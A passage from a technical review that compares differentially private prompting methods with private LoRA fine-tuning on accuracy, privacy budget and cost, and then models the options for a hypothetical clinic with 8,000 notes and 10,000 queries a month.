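For every method except synthetic demonstrations, the ε in this table covers a single one-token answer. Each run used the same set of examples to answer 100 questions, so under basic composition these methods could use a total ε of 400 per run, or 4 for each answer. For synthetic demonstrations, an ε of 4 covers all 100 answers and any number of later ones.

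In return, the synthetic method had far more data. Romijnders and colleagues list about 100,000 private examples for it, although TREC has only about 5,500. A user with eight emails couldn't run the synthetic method. Its privacy guarantee would be much more useful to a clinic with thousands of notes and a steady flow of queries.

The subsampling rows are a weak test of the method. Wu and colleagues draw one small sample per query, about 0.5% of a large dataset. The software used here drew 100 samples per answer and included each example in a sample with probability one half, which gives little privacy amplification and reuses the same examples many times.

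The methods ranked similarly on Llama 3.1 8B, except that synthetic demonstrations scored 84.9% on AGNews, almost as high as the product of experts with eight examples (85.5%). On TREC, synthetic demonstrations scored 62.1%, about 14 points below zero-shot, so a clinic should check that its demonstrations help before deploying them.

The comparison of running times also needs adjusting. On one A100 graphics processor, 2,500 AGNews answers took 0.8 hours with the product of experts and 25 examples, 6.1 hours with synthetic demonstrations and 23.8 hours with subsampling. Romijnders and colleagues call the last two prohibitive for practical use. But the 6.1 hours covers 25 runs, and the time hardly changed between the tests with 8 and 25 examples. If nearly all of that time went into writing demonstrations, writing one set took about 15 minutes. A clinic would do this once, and each later answer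 would take one model call instead of 25.

These 2026 tests also give some evidence of how much demonstrations help. Eight real examples raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22 points on AGNews, 19 on DBPedia and 12 on TREC. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 26, 18 and 3 points. Both models are small, and a leading model would probably start with higher accuracy and gain less. The GPT-3 models fit this pattern on SST-2, where one prompt with four examples added 5.3 points for Babbage and only 1.3 for the much larger Davinci. None of these papers measures the gain for a leading model from 2026.

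### Private prompts against private training

In 2023, Wu and colleagues presented their vote as more accurate than private training. At ε = 3 on SST-2, the vote with GPT-3 Davinci scored 95.8%, 1.2 points above the best result they cite for RoBERTa-large trained with DPSGD, and used only a tenth as much training data. But Davinci has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large and already scored 94.2% zero-shot. The vote's ε also covered only 10,000 answers, whereas the trained model's ε covered any number.

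Hanke and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later. The table gives their accuracy results in percent and their cost estimates in dollars. The average covers SST-2, TREC, MPQA and Disaster. All methods use ε = 8 except PromptPATE, whose reported ε is below 0.3.

| Method and model | SST-2 | TREC | Average | Set-up cost | Cost of 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote, GPT-3 Babbage | 92.8 | 26.3 | 62.6 | 0 | 17.20 |
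| Noisy vote, GPT-4 Turbo | 95.9 | 16.2 | 68.2 | 0 | 138.00 |
| PromptPATE, Claude 2.1 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 84.5 | 48.24 | 5.36 |
| Synthetic demonstrations, GPT-3 Babbage | 72.8 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| DP-OPT, GPT-3 Davinci | 92.2 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 2.10 | 6.00 |
| Prefix, RoBERTa-large | 92.3 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 7.59 | 0.40 |
| LoRA, RoBERTa-large | 93.6 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 3.45 | 0.40 |
| LoRA, Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 96.8 | 90.2 | 27.60 | 0.78 |

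On SST-2, GPT-4 Turbo with a vote was as accurate as Llama 3 8B with LoRA, but it cost almost five times as much for the first 10,000 queries, even with LoRA's training cost included. LoRA's average accuracy was 22 points higher, mostly because of TREC. GPT-4 Turbo returns probabilities for only 20 tokens, which made the vote less accurate on that dataset. Without TREC, LoRA averaged 88.0% and the vote 85.5%, and the vote was more accurate on MPQA.

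The PromptPATE row seems to mix model versions. Its SST-2 and TREC figures are identical to those Duan and colleagues published for the first version of Claude.

A fairer test uses the same model for both approaches, and several of the results allow this. LoRA scored higher in all of them:

| Model and task | Prompt-based method | Its score | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, average of four classification tasks | DP-OPT | 75.3 | 90.3 |
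| Vicuna 7B, film directors | PromptPATEGen | 74.1 | 95.0 |
| Vicuna 7B, film genres | PromptPATEGen | 41.7 | 74.4 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B, chat summaries (ROUGE-1) | PromptPATEGen | 43.4 | 48.5 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B, document questions (ROUGE-1) | Private keywords | 60.7 | 63.1 |

Training has an advantage here because it can use every private example many times, while a prompt holds only a few. Training's lead was smallest on the document questions, where LoRA scored slightly lower on BLEU than the keyword method.

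LoRA also stayed accurate at a stricter ε. With Vicuna 7B at ε = 1, it scored 93.8% on TREC and 82.1% on MPQA. At ε = 0.3, it still scored 87.6% on TREC, but its MPQA score fell to 64.4%.

For chat summaries, the prices differed much more than the scores:

| Method and model | ROUGE-1 | Total cost with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Private aggregation, GPT-3 Davinci | 41.2 | $666 |
| Private aggregation, GPT-4 Turbo | 41.8 | $3,419 |
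| PromptPATEGen, OpenLLaMA 13B | 43.4 | $19 |
| Prefix, BART-Large | 46.1 | $2 |
| LoRA, BART-Large | 48.8 | $4 |
| LoRA, Mixtral 8x7B | 52.8 | $68 |

GPT-4 Turbo's low score partly reflects how ROUGE works. In one chat, Ursula gets 93 in a French exam and Vaughn gets 65. The reference summary states the two marks in 13 words. GPT-4 Turbo's summary was accurate but scored only 31.8, because it also reported that Jana asked how she did it and that Ursula congratulated Vaughn. LoRA learns the references' short style from thousands of examples, but a list of private keywords doesn't convey that style. Readers might rank the summaries differently from ROUGE.

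### What the prices leave out

Hanke and colleagues used prices from 22 May 2024, and every model in their tables is now old. OpenAI had already replaced the original GPT-3 Babbage and Davinci with newer versions before the tests.

Some of the estimates are also inconsistent. According to the paper, the $138 vote used 100 prompts per query, but the list of settings for the Babbage vote gives ten. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, $138 fits ten prompts of about 135 tokens each, and a hundred would have cost ten times as much. The $6 for DP-OPT looks too high, because 10,000 prompts of about 51 tokens at Davinci's $2 per million come to about $1. The $666 for summaries is based on one example per prompt, and using four, as Wu and colleagues did, would raise it to about $1,670.

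The largest cost omitted here is idle time. The $27.60 for training Llama 3 8B covers 40 hours on a rented A40 graphics processor at $0.69 an hour, and the $0.78 for queries covers just over an hour. That hour is enough if the clinic collects 10,000 queries and runs them together. If doctors expect an answer at any time of day, the clinic has to keep the processor running, which costs about $497 a month at the same rate. The vote on GPT-4 Turbo would then be cheaper at 10,000 short queries a month, but not at 100,000.

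The vote is easy to reprice for a newer model. By the estimate above, 10,000 queries use about 13.5 million input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens, so the cost is

13.5 × (input price per million) + 0.1 × (output price per million).

For example, a model that charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens would reduce the $138 to $14, assuming each prompt produces a one-word answer. If the model reasons first and writes 200 extra tokens per prompt, the 100,000 calls produce another 20 million output tokens, which add $100 if the provider charges for them. The price of output can therefore affect the cost of a noisy vote on a reasoning model more than the length of the demonstrations does.

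Synthetic demonstrations are cheap because the clinic pays for them only once. Tang and colleagues estimated that one DBPedia demonstration costs $0.45 to generate with GPT-3 Babbage and $18.09 with Davinci.

### A clinic with 8,000 notes and 10,000 queries a month

Suppose the clinic's notes are each 100 tokens long and divide equally among four departments. The next table shows the total ε after a year and the millions of input tokens each method needs, excluding instructions and the short labels. At $1 per million tokens, the last two columns also give the cost in dollars.

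| Method | ε after a year | Tokens for set-up | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy vote, ten prompts of four notes | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| Noisy vote, 40 prompts of one note | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Public text labelled by a vote | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| Synthetic demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Soft prompt or LoRA | 1 | Own hardware | Own hardware |

The noisy vote among ten prompts uses ε = 1 in the first month with noise of 2.8 votes. If nine prompts choose allergy and one chooses cardiology, allergy wins about 96% of the time. To keep the total at ε = 1 for a whole year, the clinic would need noise of about 9.2 votes, and allergy would then win only about 53% of the time.

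Splitting the 40 notes into 40 prompts, with one note in each, would solve most of this problem. The noise would stay at 9.2 votes because each note is still drawn equally often, but a 90% majority would lead by 32 votes instead of 8 and win about 99% of the time. However, the clinic would pay for more calls, and the method works only if a prompt with one note is nearly as accurate as a prompt with four.

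The product of experts could replace the vote if the model returns log-probabilities. Like the vote, it would need a fresh secret sample for every query, because a fixed set of eight notes can't support 10,000 answers. Romijnders and colleagues didn't test the product of experts with fresh samples.

**Public text.** The clinic could take 100 posts from a health forum and label them with 1,000 teacher prompts, each containing one note. Without a consensus check, noise of about 76 votes again keeps the total at ε = 1. If the teachers split 700 to 300 on a post, the noise would reverse the result about once in 10,000 times. Labelling takes 100,000 calls, as many as the ten-prompt vote uses in a month. After that, each query takes one call with a single demonstration.

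**Synthetic demonstrations.** The clinic has 2,000 notes per department, much less data than the AGNews tests had. If it used 40 prompts of two notes each to generate each token, every draw would take 4% of a department's notes. That is close to the film-director test by Tang and colleagues, which drew 5% and needed σ = 1.52 for ε = 1. With the clinic's stricter δ, σ would be roughly 1.7. The largest of 100 noise values would then average about 6, so a token would need clear support from the 40 prompts to be chosen reliably.

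**Soft prompt or LoRA.** LoRA reached 82.1% on MPQA at ε = 1, and the clinic has about as many notes as MPQA has training phrases. Scaling the Llama 3 8B run to 8,000 notes and 20 passes through the data gives a training cost of about $7 if cost depends only on the number of examples, or about $54 if it also rises in proportion to their length. Running a processor all month would cost far more than the training.

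At this volume, a reusable prompt needs far fewer tokens than a vote and lets the clinic answer more queries than it planned for. The prompt loses part of that advantage if the clinic keeps updating it. Labelling 100 new posts every month with the same notes would bring the total privacy loss to about ε = 3.6 after a year, close to the ε = 4 for the ten-prompt vote. The clinic could instead rebuild the prompt once a year, or use only notes that earlier versions had not used.
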